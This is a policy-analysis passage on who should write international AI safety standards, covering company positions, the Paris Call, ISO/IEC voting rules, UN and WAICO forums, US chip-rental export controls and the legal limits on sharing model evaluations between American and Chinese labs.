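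Cohere would gain from either version. It sells AI systems to banks, telecommunications companies and defence ministries, and presents itself as a supplier of "sovereign" AI, which a country or company can run under its own control. If three competitors wrote the standard, Cohere might have to pay auditors approved by those competitors before it could sell to a bank in Toronto. If Canada and Germany helped to write it, they would be more receptive to Cohere's views, since it has agreed to buy the German lab Aleph Alpha. Gomez also has some access to the United Nations. AI for Good, an initiative of the UN's telecommunications agency, lists him as a member of its global commission in *Commissioner — Aidan Gomez*.

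Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, has criticized the Americans more harshly and been less specific about an alternative. *'A cover for the negligence'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he told CNBC the American debate had been a cover for the negligence of some of Mistral's competitors. He said companies need systems that can contain AI agents, because an agent with many tools may do things nobody expects. Mistral already provides such monitoring systems to its business customers and has no plans to slow the development of its own models. A standard based on Mensch's remarks would suit Mistral, because it would regulate how customers use agents but not the pace of development.

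Mistral also has a specific reason to care how drafters write safety tests. It came ninth and last in the Future of Life Institute's summer ranking, behind Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek. Mistral argued in Boursorama's *Mistral dernier d'un classement sur la gestion des risques IA* that the institute had designed the ranking for closed models. Mistral publishes the parameters of many of its models, so the companies that use them decide how to deploy them and can build their own safety controls. This is a reasonable objection to any criterion that rewards a developer for monitoring its users, but it doesn't explain the whole result, because a lab can say how it tests whether its models help people make weapons even if it publishes their parameters. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said that Mistral had not even answered the questionnaire, unlike most of the companies.

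On open-weight models, Mistral has more in common with DeepSeek than with Anthropic, so French and Chinese delegations could easily end up defending the same clause.

Mensch's larger complaint is about access. In June the US government ordered Anthropic to block foreigners from using its most advanced models, and European customers lost access for some weeks. Washington lifted the restriction at the end of the month. "Nobody asked our opinion," Mensch wrote in Le Monde, according to ITPro's *Europe must invest in its own AI companies*. He proposed that Europe build its own frontier models. A shared safety standard would do little to prevent such a cutoff, because Washington could still restrict a model that had passed every test.

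There is little evidence that Chinese developers are asking for broader international standards. Tang Jie, the founder of Zhipu, wrote in an internal memo that frontier AI should remain broadly accessible and not be controlled by a few. He added that safety was now "the fundamental prerequisite" for any technology powerful enough to alter civilisation, according to a Bloomberg report carried by Advisor Perspectives. The memo predates Amodei's essays, and in the reported passages Tang doesn't say who should write standards. Zhipu has a clear interest in broad access because it attracts foreign users by publishing its models. Chinese companies may be leaving the argument over which forum should set standards to their government, but this is a guess.

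The same report complicates the Chinese case for openness. Unnamed people told Bloomberg that Chinese officials had talked with Alibaba and other companies about the security risks of their strongest models, and that limits on foreign access were among the options. The talks were at an early stage, and Alibaba did not respond. If Beijing limited access, European companies that had built products on Chinese models would be about as helpless as Anthropic's European customers were in June.

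### The Paris Call

A larger group of companies endorsed common standards on 9 November, at a meeting that President Emmanuel Macron hosted in Paris. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists ten companies that signed the resulting declaration: OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral, Cohere, Hugging Face, Black Forest Labs, Domyn, Sakana AI and Synthesia. It also lists six governments: France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain. Google, Meta, the United States and China didn't sign, although the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussion.

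The signatories agreed to develop and follow common technical standards, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) reports that the evaluations would cover cyberattacks, nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical weapons, and loss of control. Signatories would publish the non-sensitive results in a standard format in one public repository. The article also says developers promised to let qualified independent experts evaluate their models and to build in ways of shutting them down. Governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers and said they would clarify who is liable when a system causes large-scale harm, including across borders.

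A public repository would make it easier for outsiders to compare labs. At present they have to read each lab's system card, and the cards may report different tests run under different conditions. If the repository used a common format, a researcher in Beijing or Nairobi could at least see whether the numbers were comparable.

CeSIA, a French safety group, complained that the declaration lacks enforcement power, and the declaration sets no shared risk limits. The French presidency's statement gives no timetable or penalties, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). So the Paris Call repeats the main weakness of the 2024 Seoul Commitments, and it is weaker in one respect, because the Seoul signatories promised to set thresholds for themselves.

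OpenAI and Anthropic gave up nothing by signing. They can support a common framework in Paris while they plan SAFA at home, and use whichever is ready first. The declaration is open to new signatories, so China or DeepSeek could join. But the evaluation work would build on an international network of government testing institutes that had no Chinese founding member, and a Chinese signatory would be accepting a text others had finished.

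### How ISO and IEC write a standard

Only countries vote on the ISO and IEC subcommittee for artificial intelligence, and each has one vote. An engineer from OpenAI works through the American National Standards Institute, one from Moonshot through the Standardization Administration of China, and one from Mistral through France's AFNOR. Each company has to persuade its own national body to support a position before that body will argue for it internationally.

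Suppose someone wants an international standard for testing how well a model can hack. Under the ISO/IEC Directives, the organisations' common rulebook, the usual path is as follows:

1. A national body proposes the work. Two-thirds of the participating members that vote must agree, and in a large subcommittee at least five must commit themselves to taking an active part.
2. Experts whom the national bodies nominate write a working draft. They contribute as individuals and don't cast national votes.
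3. The subcommittee sends a committee draft to its members, who comment until there is consensus. Consensus means that no important group keeps up its opposition on a matter of substance. It doesn't require unanimity.
4. All national bodies, including those outside the subcommittee, have 12 weeks to vote on a revised draft.
5. If the draft passes and needs no technical changes, ISO and IEC can publish it. Otherwise they normally hold one more vote, on a final text.

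A draft passes the fourth step if two-thirds of the votes cast by participating members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are against. Abstentions don't count. A vote against counts only if the country gives technical reasons. Objecting to a hacking test because an American proposed it wouldn't be enough, but a resourceful engineer can usually find a technical reason.

If 30 participating members all vote and nobody else does, a draft with 22 votes in favour and 8 against fails. Its 73 per cent support is above two-thirds, but 27 per cent opposition is too high. At 23 to 7, opposition falls to 23 per cent and the draft passes. China or the United States would therefore need seven allies to block a text and 22 to pass one.

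Countries outside the subcommittee can change this result. If the participating members vote 24 to 6 in favour and ten outside countries vote against, the opposition has 16 of 40 votes, or 40 per cent, and the draft fails. If those ten countries vote in favour instead, the draft can pass with a 20 to 10 vote among the participating members, which meets both limits exactly. With fewer than 20 of those members in favour, it fails however outside countries vote, because the two-thirds test counts only participating members. A bloc of friendly countries is therefore more useful for stopping a standard than for passing one.

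Big companies also have more influence than the principle of one vote per country suggests. Google has offices in many countries and can place employees on several national committees, while a young developer like Moonshot mostly has access to only one. Still, the process lets a Chinese company propose wording before the structure of the text is fixed, which neither SAFA nor the White House Accord allows.

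The record on frontier risks is much weaker. The subcommittee first met in Beijing in April 2018, with the American institute running its secretariat. It took until July 2022, four months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, to publish its standard vocabulary for AI, ISO/IEC 22989. It published guidance on managing AI risk in February 2023. Its best-known standard, ISO/IEC 42001, came out that December and sets out how an organisation should manage AI, including by assigning responsibilities, assessing risks and reviewing its own performance.

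None of these documents limits how many hacking tasks a model may complete. A lab could in principle hold a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001 and release a model that was very good at hacking banks, as long as it had followed a proper process in deciding to release it. The subcommittee has begun work on testing, including red-teaming, which is closer to what the labs do, but a method for red-teaming doesn't set a limit on what a model may be able to do.

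Some approved organisations can skip the first three steps and submit a finished specification directly to the national vote. In 2021 an affiliate of the Linux Foundation used this procedure to turn SPDX, a format for listing the components of a program, into an ISO/IEC standard. Appia, the OpenAI-backed foundation that the Linux Foundation hosts, could try the same with its criteria for assessors. That might save a couple of years, but it would skip the slow early steps that give the ISO process much of its fairness, and leave the other countries commenting on a document whose structure OpenAI and its partners had chosen.

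An ISO/IEC standard has one legal advantage over a private text. Under World Trade Organization rules, governments that write technical regulations for goods are supposed to base them on relevant international standards where these exist and would work. It is doubtful how far these rules cover a model that customers use over the internet, since that looks more like a service than a good. They would more clearly cover a robot or a medical device with a model inside it.

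### The United Nations

The Chinese government says it wants the United Nations at the centre of international AI rule-making. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University writes in *Beyond the AI race* (Tsinghua CISS, 2026) that China has stressed the UN's role in giving developed and developing countries an equal voice in the rules. China's position reflects self-interest as well as principle. American allies are a minority of the UN's 193 members, and China has put years of diplomacy into the rest. Wong and Fedasiuk (2026) report in *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership* that China issued a Global AI Governance Initiative in 2023, followed by a 2024 plan to help countries build AI capacity and a 2025 action plan.

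The UN now has two bodies of its own for AI, which the General Assembly set up in August 2025. One is a scientific panel of 40 experts, who serve as individuals. The other is an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance. They are meant to work in sequence:

1. The panel reviews existing research and writes a yearly summary for governments. Its mandate is to inform policy without prescribing any.
2. Governments discuss the findings at the dialogue, with companies and researchers present.
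3. The chairs write a summary of what participants said.

The process ends after the third step without producing a standard. If governments wanted one, they could ask a technical body to draft it or start negotiating a treaty, which would bind only the countries that joined it. The Security Council can bind every member of the UN, but the United States and China can each veto its decisions, and Kratsios has already told the council that the United States rejects centralised control of AI.

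The panel could still be useful to people who write standards elsewhere. Eric Xu's point that Chinese developers may not perceive the risks seen at American labs is partly a complaint about evidence, and a panel with scientists from many countries could examine that evidence without belonging to either side. It has no computers to test frontier models and no right to enter labs, so it would depend on what OpenAI, DeepSeek and other developers choose to show it. Its mandate also excludes military uses of AI, which complicates research on hacking because criminals, armies and corporate security teams can all use the same AI capabilities.

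The International Telecommunication Union, a separate UN agency, writes technical standards, mostly for networks. Companies can join it themselves, so Huawei or Cohere could take part more directly than at ISO. But its expertise is in making equipment work together, and few people who evaluate frontier models have reason to attend its meetings.

Governments agreed to create the panel and the dialogue in September 2024 and scheduled the first dialogue for July 2026. The leading labs released several generations of models in the nearly two years between those dates.

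### WAICO, China's own organisation

The Chinese government proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025 and had a signed agreement a year later, according to Gokce's *29 countries sign agreement to establish World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai* (2026). Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), a state media report, names Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan, Russia and Indonesia among the founders. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) adds Brazil, Venezuela, Ethiopia and Cameroon, and places the body outside the UN system.

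That last point fits poorly with China's position in 2023, when its foreign ministry supported discussing an AI institution within the UN framework. UN Secretary-General António Guterres nevertheless attended the signing and called WAICO a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 initiative, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). His presence gave WAICO some of the UN's prestige, but the UN has no control over the organisation as a result.

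Xi told the Shanghai conference that WAICO would help to align AI rules and technical standards around the world, but it is unclear how. Signatories usually have to ratify an agreement of this kind before it takes effect, and members must then choose officials and agree a budget. After that, WAICO could write its own standards, recommend Chinese ones, or ask its members to coordinate their votes at ISO. Xinhua's accounts give its aims, such as making AI beneficial, safe and fair, but describe no voting rules or power to make a member adopt anything.

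Many members may be attracted by training and technology rather than standards. Xi also promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses over five years. A ministry in Ethiopia could reasonably want those places and cheap open-weight models while having no opinion about thresholds for hacking tests. The forum Altman proposed in July would also reward participants with access to technology. In both cases, a country that needs the technology has little bargaining power over the rules that come with it.

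According to its founding agreement, WAICO is independent. It is hard to judge this early whether it is independent of Beijing in practice, but most of the available signs suggest it is not. It is based in Shanghai, the Chinese president describes it as a major move by China, and China appears to be the only founder with labs near the frontier. Gu Lingyu, a Chinese researcher at Peking University quoted by Advisor Perspectives, said China's voice in international rule-making "does not yet match its strength".

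WAICO's location alone is weak evidence of how much China controls it. The World Bank and the International Monetary Fund are in Washington, and the United States has great influence over both but does not decide everything they do. Better evidence will be who appoints WAICO's head, who pays for it, and whether Brazil or Indonesia ever outvotes China. A good test would be whether WAICO published the result if a model from DeepSeek or Moonshot failed a safety evaluation. Doing so would give Western governments a reason to take its other findings seriously.

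### Comparing the routes

| Route | Speed so far | Technical depth | Membership | Force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO and IEC | More than four years from the subcommittee's first meeting to a standard AI vocabulary | High for management and terminology; no limits for frontier risks | National standards bodies, including those of the United States and China | Voluntary, but laws and contracts can adopt the text |
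| United Nations | Nearly two years from the decision to the date set for the first dialogue | A panel reviews research but can't test models | 193 countries | None without a treaty or a Security Council decision |
| WAICO | One year from proposal to signed agreement | Unproven; would probably rely on Chinese labs and institutes | 29 founders, without the United States | No known power over members |
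| Paris Call | A declaration at one meeting; no timetable for the work | Names the risks; leaves the methods to existing institutes | Six governments and ten companies, none of them Chinese | Voluntary, with no penalties |

International efforts move more slowly when they include the countries most likely to object. WAICO and the Paris Call were quick partly because those countries were not members. The ISO process includes both the United States and China and has a real voting rule, but at its past pace, a hacking test proposed today would arrive around 2030. Amodei and Altman have a point when they say that the technology will keep advancing in the meantime.

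Politics can also influence each of the broader routes. Countries can vote in blocs at the UN and, to a lesser extent, at ISO. If China supplied most of WAICO's expertise, WAICO would have the same fault that critics find in SAFA, with a government in place of three companies. This doesn't make the American drafts more neutral, but it does mean that calling a standard "international" is a weak guarantee of fairness unless someone also says who drafts it, who votes on it and who sees the evidence.

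The work could be divided. A small group of labs and testing institutes could develop the method for a hacking test in months, publish it with the evidence, and submit it to ISO as a draft that national bodies could rewrite. Scientists on the UN panel could review the evidence. Governments would have to settle the limits, such as how many tasks are too many, because these are closer to political choices. Chinese engineers would need to help develop the method, which would be hard because American export rules restrict some of what US companies may share.

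A standard also needs an authority to adopt it, and the European Union is an obvious candidate. *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Mills, 2026) reports that by 1 September the European Commission had sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies under the AI Act. If European regulators accepted an ISO test as evidence of compliance, OpenAI and Alibaba would both have a commercial reason to run it, without Washington or Beijing having to agree to anything.

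### What Washington loses by staying away

Wong and Fedasiuk argue that the United States should take part in the broad forums out of self-interest, because the country that sets standards strengthens its technological lead and gives its companies an advantage abroad. Chinese rules embed the Communist Party's political preferences, so their spread would make exporting easier for Chinese companies and more costly for American ones. Even if China's diplomacy is mostly performance, they write, it still earns China goodwill.

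If a WAICO member copied China's question-bank test for chatbots, DeepSeek would already have the staff and test results, and would mainly need to translate the results. OpenAI would have to hire staff and produce test results for that one market. If the test included questions about that government's reputation, OpenAI would also have to choose between losing the market and training its model to avoid criticising the government.

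The danger is real where governments copy Chinese rules, but Wong and Fedasiuk are less convincing when they point to the popularity of Chinese models. Chinese models accounted for 63 per cent of American traffic on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, in the first week of July, according to Advisor Perspectives. That figure leaves out customers who buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic. But a model can spread without the rules of the country that made it. Airbnb, for example, uses Alibaba's Qwen in its customer service chatbot without filing anything with a Chinese regulator. The refusals that developers trained into a model to satisfy Chinese rules may spread with it, though users can often remove them from an open-weight model.

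The argument also applies more in some places than others. The United States takes part in ISO, where its national institute has run the AI subcommittee's secretariat. It has most to lose at the UN, where discussion will continue without it, and in countries that are still deciding whose rules to copy. ChinaTechNews quotes an unnamed American scholar at the Shanghai conference who went further, saying that "we've completely ceded the AI-governance agenda to China". That seems too pessimistic, because little of the agenda has become a written test anywhere, and the same article calls China's own rules inadequate on frontier risks.

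Washington's position has shifted slightly. In April Bessent attacked Senator Bernie Sanders for inviting foreigners to "tell the United States how to regulate AI", after two Chinese experts joined a panel that Sanders hosted. In November Bessent joined Macron's discussion with foreign leaders on nearly the same subject, though his government did not sign the result. The British government, which also took part in the Paris meeting, wants to advance international standards when it chairs the G20 in 2027, according to Libnanews. The United States and China are both G20 members.

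## How geography limits a shared agreement

If the G20 or another forum agreed on a test of how well a model can hack, some authority would still have to make Moonshot and OpenAI run it, and governments mostly have power over people, property and sales in their own territory. Lawmakers can attach a rule to the place where a developer trains a model, the market where a company offers it, or the country where the owner has its headquarters. Amodei's limits on training runs would depend on the place of training, Australia's planned law would depend on the market, and the newest American chip controls depend on the location of the headquarters.

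### One model in three jurisdictions

In November 2026, Beijing-based Moonshot published all the weights (parameters) of Kimi K3.1 Pro. People's Daily's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026) calls it the world's largest open-source model by number of parameters. Suppose that Hugging Face hosts the files and that an insurer in Lyon downloads them to build a chatbot for its customers. Hugging Face is a New York company, according to Guangming Online's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026).

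China has more power over Moonshot than any other country does, but its main safety test is limited to services in China. The Interim Measures require Moonshot to assess the chatbot it runs there, but nobody in Beijing has to assess a chatbot that uses Moonshot's model abroad, such as one in Lyon.

American law requires very little of anyone in this chain. The state laws on catastrophic risk apply to developers, and Hugging Face only stores a file that another company made. California could in principle pursue Moonshot if it was big enough to fall under the state's law, but collecting a fine would be difficult because most of Moonshot's staff and money are in China. Hugging Face is much easier to reach, and a federal ban on Chinese models would probably require it to take the files down. Washington has spent months arguing over whether to ban or restrict those models, according to Homeland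 Security Newswire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft*.

The European Union's AI Act puts duties on Moonshot because it applies to anyone who places a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever they are based. A developer that publishes its model's parameters under an open licence is exempt from some of the paperwork, unless the model poses what the act calls systemic risk. The law presumes such a risk when training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Above that limit, the developer must test the model, report incidents, reduce serious risks and keep the model secure.

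The number of parameters alone doesn't tell us whether Kimi K3.1 Pro is over that limit. A common estimate is:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters active for each token × training tokens

Moonshot's 2025 model Kimi K2 had about a trillion parameters but used only 32 billion for any one token. Moonshot trained it on 15.5 trillion tokens. Training therefore took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, less than a third of the European threshold. A model with three times as many active parameters and 20 trillion training tokens would exceed the threshold.

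The insurer's duties are lighter. It must tell customers that they are talking to a machine, and once the act's high-risk provisions apply, it will face stricter rules if it uses the model to price life insurance. If it retrains the model, the European Commission's guidelines treat it as the provider of the new version only when the retraining takes more than about a third of the original computation. Hardly any of Moonshot's customers would use that much, so the duty to test for hacking ability stays with Moonshot, the company European regulators would find hardest to reach. Regulators could fine Moonshot and order the model off the market, but the insurer would still have its copy.

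Moonshot could also declare that the model is not for use in the European Union. Under the same guidelines, a company that built a product on the model anyway would become its provider, so the insurer would have to document a training run it knew almost nothing about.

### Refusing customers by country and owner

American labs add their own geographic rules. In July 2024 OpenAI began blocking developers in mainland China from its API. Google does not offer Gemini there. In September 2025 Anthropic barred companies more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by companies in China or other regions it doesn't serve. OpenAI's block depended on the user's location, whereas Anthropic's policy excluded Alibaba's staff in Singapore as well as Hangzhou. The Chinese government blocks ChatGPT, and the Interim Measures let it act against foreign services that break Chinese rules.

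Americans can test Chinese models far more easily than the Chinese can test American ones. CAISI could evaluate GLM-5.2 without permission because Zhipu had published it. A tester at CAICT in Beijing can't legitimately open an account with Anthropic. She could buy access through a reseller, but she couldn't be certain which model was answering, and testing it with a few hundred attempted cyberattacks might get the account closed. Anthropic could also dismiss her results because she had broken its terms.

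These bans should be the easiest obstacle to remove. Anthropic wrote its own policy and could make an exception for a named institute running an agreed set of tests. But the US government can override a lab's decision, as it did in June when it cut off Anthropic's foreign customers, so a Chinese institute couldn't be sure of finishing a test.

### Renting chips in a third country

American export controls already applied to advanced chips sent to China, or to companies headquartered there wherever they operated, according to The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). A Chinese lab could often avoid the controls by renting computing power in a foreign data centre instead of buying chips. On 16 November the US Commerce Department restricted such rentals.

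Under the new rule, a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere if it knows that the centre will provide a Chinese-headquartered company with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". The law firm Katten explains in *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) that the limit applies to a single site or to linked sites together. To get a chip's score, take the trillions of operations it can perform each second and multiply by the number of bits in each operation. For Nvidia's H100:

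1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800 units per chip

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

That is close to the 750 H100 or H200 chips in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* gives a lower figure of about 330 "more advanced" chips. That is about right for Nvidia's later Blackwell generation, which scores a little more than twice as much per chip.

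DeepSeek reported training its V3 model in 2024 on 2,048 H800 chips, a version of the H100 with slower connections. That is almost three times the new limit. With 750 such chips, the same run would have taken about five months instead of two. The limit would therefore slow a lab working at 2024 scale but not stop it. It is much tighter for newer models. V3 has 671 billion parameters, while Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion, according to Global Times' *Alibaba's open-source AI model Qwen overtakes Meta, Google to claim top spot* (2026).

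The rule also requires licences for shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, where Commerce sees a higher risk that chips will end up in China. Consider a data centre in Malaysia that wants 2,000 new H100s:

- If it plans to rent them to DeepSeek, the supplier needs a licence because of the tenant.
- If it is a Malaysian company and plans to rent them to local banks, the supplier needs a licence because of the country.
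- If an American company owns the centre and rents them to the same banks, the supplier needs no licence but must report to the department every month.

An intermediary would not help DeepSeek much. Katten says the rule also covers a customer elsewhere that trains models for a Chinese company, and that a supplier must presume a forbidden use if the data centre won't provide information about its customers. Even chips that arrived before the rule may need new authorisation if their owner starts renting them to a Chinese lab, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

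### Chips as a reward for compliance

Chinese labs can manage without American models, but they want American chips, so Washington can offer access to chips in return for following a safety standard. The Commerce Department will consider licences for large-scale chip rental case by case. It could, for example, let DeepSeek rent 2,000 chips if the lab ran an agreed hacking test and let an inspector check the result. Renting suits this bargain better than selling, because a data centre can cut off a customer that stops complying.

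The department has not proposed such a bargain. According to National Law Review, it reviews shipments to the five new countries based on US security and foreign policy, the destination country's own export controls and that country's help with enforcement. None of these depends on whether the Chinese tenant has tested its models. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports that President Trump suggested China might be able to buy Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they are no longer the most advanced. On those terms, a Chinese lab could get the chips without running any safety tests.

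The reward might also be smaller than it looks. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Chinese companies had ordered few H200s, the best Nvidia chip they may buy under licence, because China was trying to build its own supply (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). He also called the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. A government that believes this will hesitate to help a Chinese lab catch up, even if the lab behaves well.

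Beijing sees the controls as punishment. Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called the new rule "typical economic coercion" and "long-arm jurisdiction", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026).

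The US and Chinese governments disagree about whether it was normal for Chinese companies to rent advanced chips abroad. Washington has long refused to sell China the best chips, so it sees the rentals as a gap in the ban and a licence to rent as a favour. Beijing sees a contract between a Malaysian company and a Chinese one, neither of them American, which was often legal until November. In its view, the United States has taken away an ordinary purchase and might restore part of it on conditions. Both descriptions are fair, so adding a safety test to the licence wouldn't by itself make the offer more welcome to Beijing.

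China uses its own exports in a similar way. It had suspended a ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, and NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* reported that the suspension was due to expire in late November. Beijing therefore objects more to being the target of such pressure than to the method.

### Pax Silica

The day before the chip rule, the United States and nine partners signed a declaration in San Francisco under Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on AI supply chains. The partners were Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom.

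Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reproduces the declaration. The signatories agreed to protect critical infrastructure, such as ports, energy systems and data networks, and "sensitive technologies", which include knowledge and software as well as goods. They also resolved to set up working groups, including one on the security and resilience of AI. They set no tests for models and no penalty for ignoring the declaration. The text refers to "hostile actors" but does not mention China.

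Asked about the agreement, Foreign Ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning said that AI should benefit all humanity and that China opposed closed, exclusive groups and divisions along ideological lines, according to VOA (2026). When Pax Silica began, the State Department said it was not meant to isolate any country. But Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge of it, has accused opponents of using dependency "as a leash" and said in a speech published by the Hudson Institute that the United States must make American-led systems "the global default". A Chinese official could reasonably expect a safety standard from the same governments to serve that goal.

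Even the partners gained little access to chips. Singapore signed the declaration on Sunday, and on Monday the Commerce Department put it on the list of countries that need licences. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that the rule also created a new licence requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for some approved entities. If partners that sign a declaration still need permission to buy chips, a Chinese lab has little reason to expect better treatment for signing a safety standard.

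Only some of Pax Silica's members signed the agreement in San Francisco. Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* reports that by the summer the group had 24 countries, as well as the European Union and Taiwan. European governments worried about vague definitions, their freedom to regulate and the word "superintelligence", according to Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026). *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission were expected to sign a week later, but their signatures remain unconfirmed. The text uses "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term, with a footnote explaining that some participants take it to mean "artificial intelligence". Ten friendly governments needed that footnote to agree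 on what to call the technology, and they would find it much harder to agree on a limit on hacking ability.

### Parameters that nobody can recall

Customs officers can stop a shipment of chips, but nobody can recall a model's parameters once they are published. If testers found that Kimi K3.1 Pro could help someone make a dangerous pathogen, Moonshot could delete it from Hugging Face, but existing copies would still work.

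OpenAI can correct a mistake by changing a model on its own servers, whereas Moonshot has to catch mistakes before it publishes a model's weights. A release standard for open-weight models therefore has to require testing before publication, and the tests have to be harsher than for a closed model. Testers should try to train the refusals out of the model, because some users will. They should also give it better tools than the developer supplies, and leave some margin below the danger level for techniques that people invent later. Moonshot could lower the risk by first offering a new model as a service for a few weeks and watching how people misuse it.

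Only the government of the country where the lab works can easily enforce such a delay. Homeland Security Newswire reports that China's standards body has begun drafting rules for how developers release open models and how others reuse them. If Beijing adopted them, Moonshot would have to comply before uploading any model. An American standard could not delay a Kimi model unless Moonshot or the Chinese government accepted it, so the standard needs Chinese consent more on this point than on any other.

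The US government has removed the only export control it had written specifically for model parameters. The control was part of the Biden-era AI Diffusion Rule, which the Commerce Department never enforced. It exempted published parameters, so its removal matters more to Anthropic, which keeps its parameters private, than to Moonshot, which publishes them.

Models built on Chinese parameters can also be released abroad under other names. The Japanese company Rakuten launched Rakuten AI 3.0 in March as the country's largest model, with some government funding, and its configuration files showed it was built on DeepSeek V3, according to Homeland Security Newswire. Singapore's flagship model, Sea-Lion, is built on Alibaba's Qwen. A Japanese safety rule for Rakuten's model would therefore partly test DeepSeek's work, and Rakuten would have to look for inherited flaws without DeepSeek's training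 records.

### How many models build on Chinese ones

One figure in circulation is that about 70 per cent of derivative models on Hugging Face, meaning models made by retraining, compressing or otherwise adapting another, build on Chinese base models. The closest measured figure is from Stanford researchers, who found that Chinese models were the base for 63 per cent of new fine-tuned models on the site in September 2025, according to The Decoder.

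As a share of all existing derivatives, 70 per cent looks much too high. Constellation Research (2026) quotes an August report in which Hugging Face counted 151,448 derivatives of Qwen, 2.6 times Meta's total, and 82,506 for Google. Meta must therefore have about 58,000, which gives the two American companies some 141,000 together. For Chinese models to have 70 per cent of the total, they would need at least 328,000 derivatives even if no other company in the world had any:

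141,000 × 70 ÷ 30 ≈ 328,000

Chinese developers other than Alibaba would have to supply about 177,000 of those, more than Qwen. That is very unlikely, because Hugging Face ranks Google second and Unsloth, a community account, third, so no other Chinese developer comes close to Qwen.

Alibaba claims more than 300,000 Qwen derivatives, about twice Hugging Face's count. Qwen would have 68 per cent of the combined total if Alibaba's figure were added to Hugging Face's counts for Google and Meta, but that share mixes two ways of counting and leaves out all other developers.

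The figure could be right for new models in a recent month, since the Chinese share was already 63 per cent a year earlier and Qwen was gaining about 200 derivatives a day in 2026, but it doesn't hold everywhere. *Chinese AI models underpin nearly half of S.Korean developers' new releases* (Ma, 2026), published in the Global Times, reports that of 1,845 models South Korean accounts published between January and August, 49.3 per cent built on Chinese models and 35.9 per cent on American ones.

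Many derivatives also have almost no users. Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models* excludes those with five or fewer downloads and still finds that Qwen's share grew throughout 2025. So Chinese models are very probably the most common base for new derivatives, even though the 70 per cent figure is unproven. A rule that made Alibaba test Qwen properly before release would benefit tens of thousands of developers whom no single government could supervise.

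### What engineers may legally share

The law would limit what American and Chinese engineers could tell each other if they tried to write that rule together. In January 2025 the Commerce Department put Zhipu on its Entity List. American companies need a licence to give a listed company any goods, software or technical information covered by the export rules. The list had about 1,100 Chinese entries in September 2025, according to Reuters' *US expands export blacklist to include Chinese subsidiaries*.

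That month the department extended the restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed companies, but it soon suspended the extension until 10 November 2026 (Swanson, 2025, *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" For One Year*). If the extension applies again, an American lab would have to trace the owners of every Chinese participant before holding a workshop.

These rules mostly don't cover published information, so Anthropic can post a hacking test on its website and Zhipu can download it. But a serious joint standard would also require labs to share two kinds of private information, which the rules make harder. Labs hide some test questions so that nobody can train a model on the answers, and they rarely publish their best methods for drawing out dangerous abilities.

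An exemption for standards work covers part of this. The department created it in 2020 because American engineers were avoiding telecommunications standards meetings that Huawei attended, for fear of breaking the law. In 2022 it extended the exemption to all listed companies. Participants may release less sensitive technology and software, and some encryption technology, without a licence if they do so to develop a voluntary standard that they intend to publish.

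An OpenAI engineer could therefore discuss most of a draft hacking test with a Zhipu engineer at an ISO meeting. The exemption would be less useful for a private exchange of incident reports not meant to produce a standard. It probably would not cover American help with China's planned standard for AI agents, because that standard would be mandatory.

### A foreign evaluator inside a lab

If an American lab shows controlled technology to a Chinese citizen who is not a US permanent resident, US law generally treats this as an export to China, even if it happens in a conversation in San Francisco. An evaluator sent by Zhipu would also be acting for a company on the US Entity List, so the lab would probably need a licence before showing her anything important that it hadn't published. A scientist from a Chinese university that isn't on the list could see more, but someone would have to check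 for controlled technology before she read a document or joined a meeting. The advantage of an embedded evaluator is that the lab doesn't choose what she sees, and this screening would remove much of that advantage.

An American evaluator at DeepSeek would instead have trouble getting the findings out of China. China's Data Security Law of 2021 forbids organisations to give data stored in China to foreign courts or law enforcement bodies without official approval. Companies must also pass a security assessment before sending abroad what the state classifies as "important data". CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which also enforces the chip controls, so DeepSeek's lawyers would have good reason to worry that an evaluator's notes about the lab's computers would reach the officials who decide which chips the lab may use.

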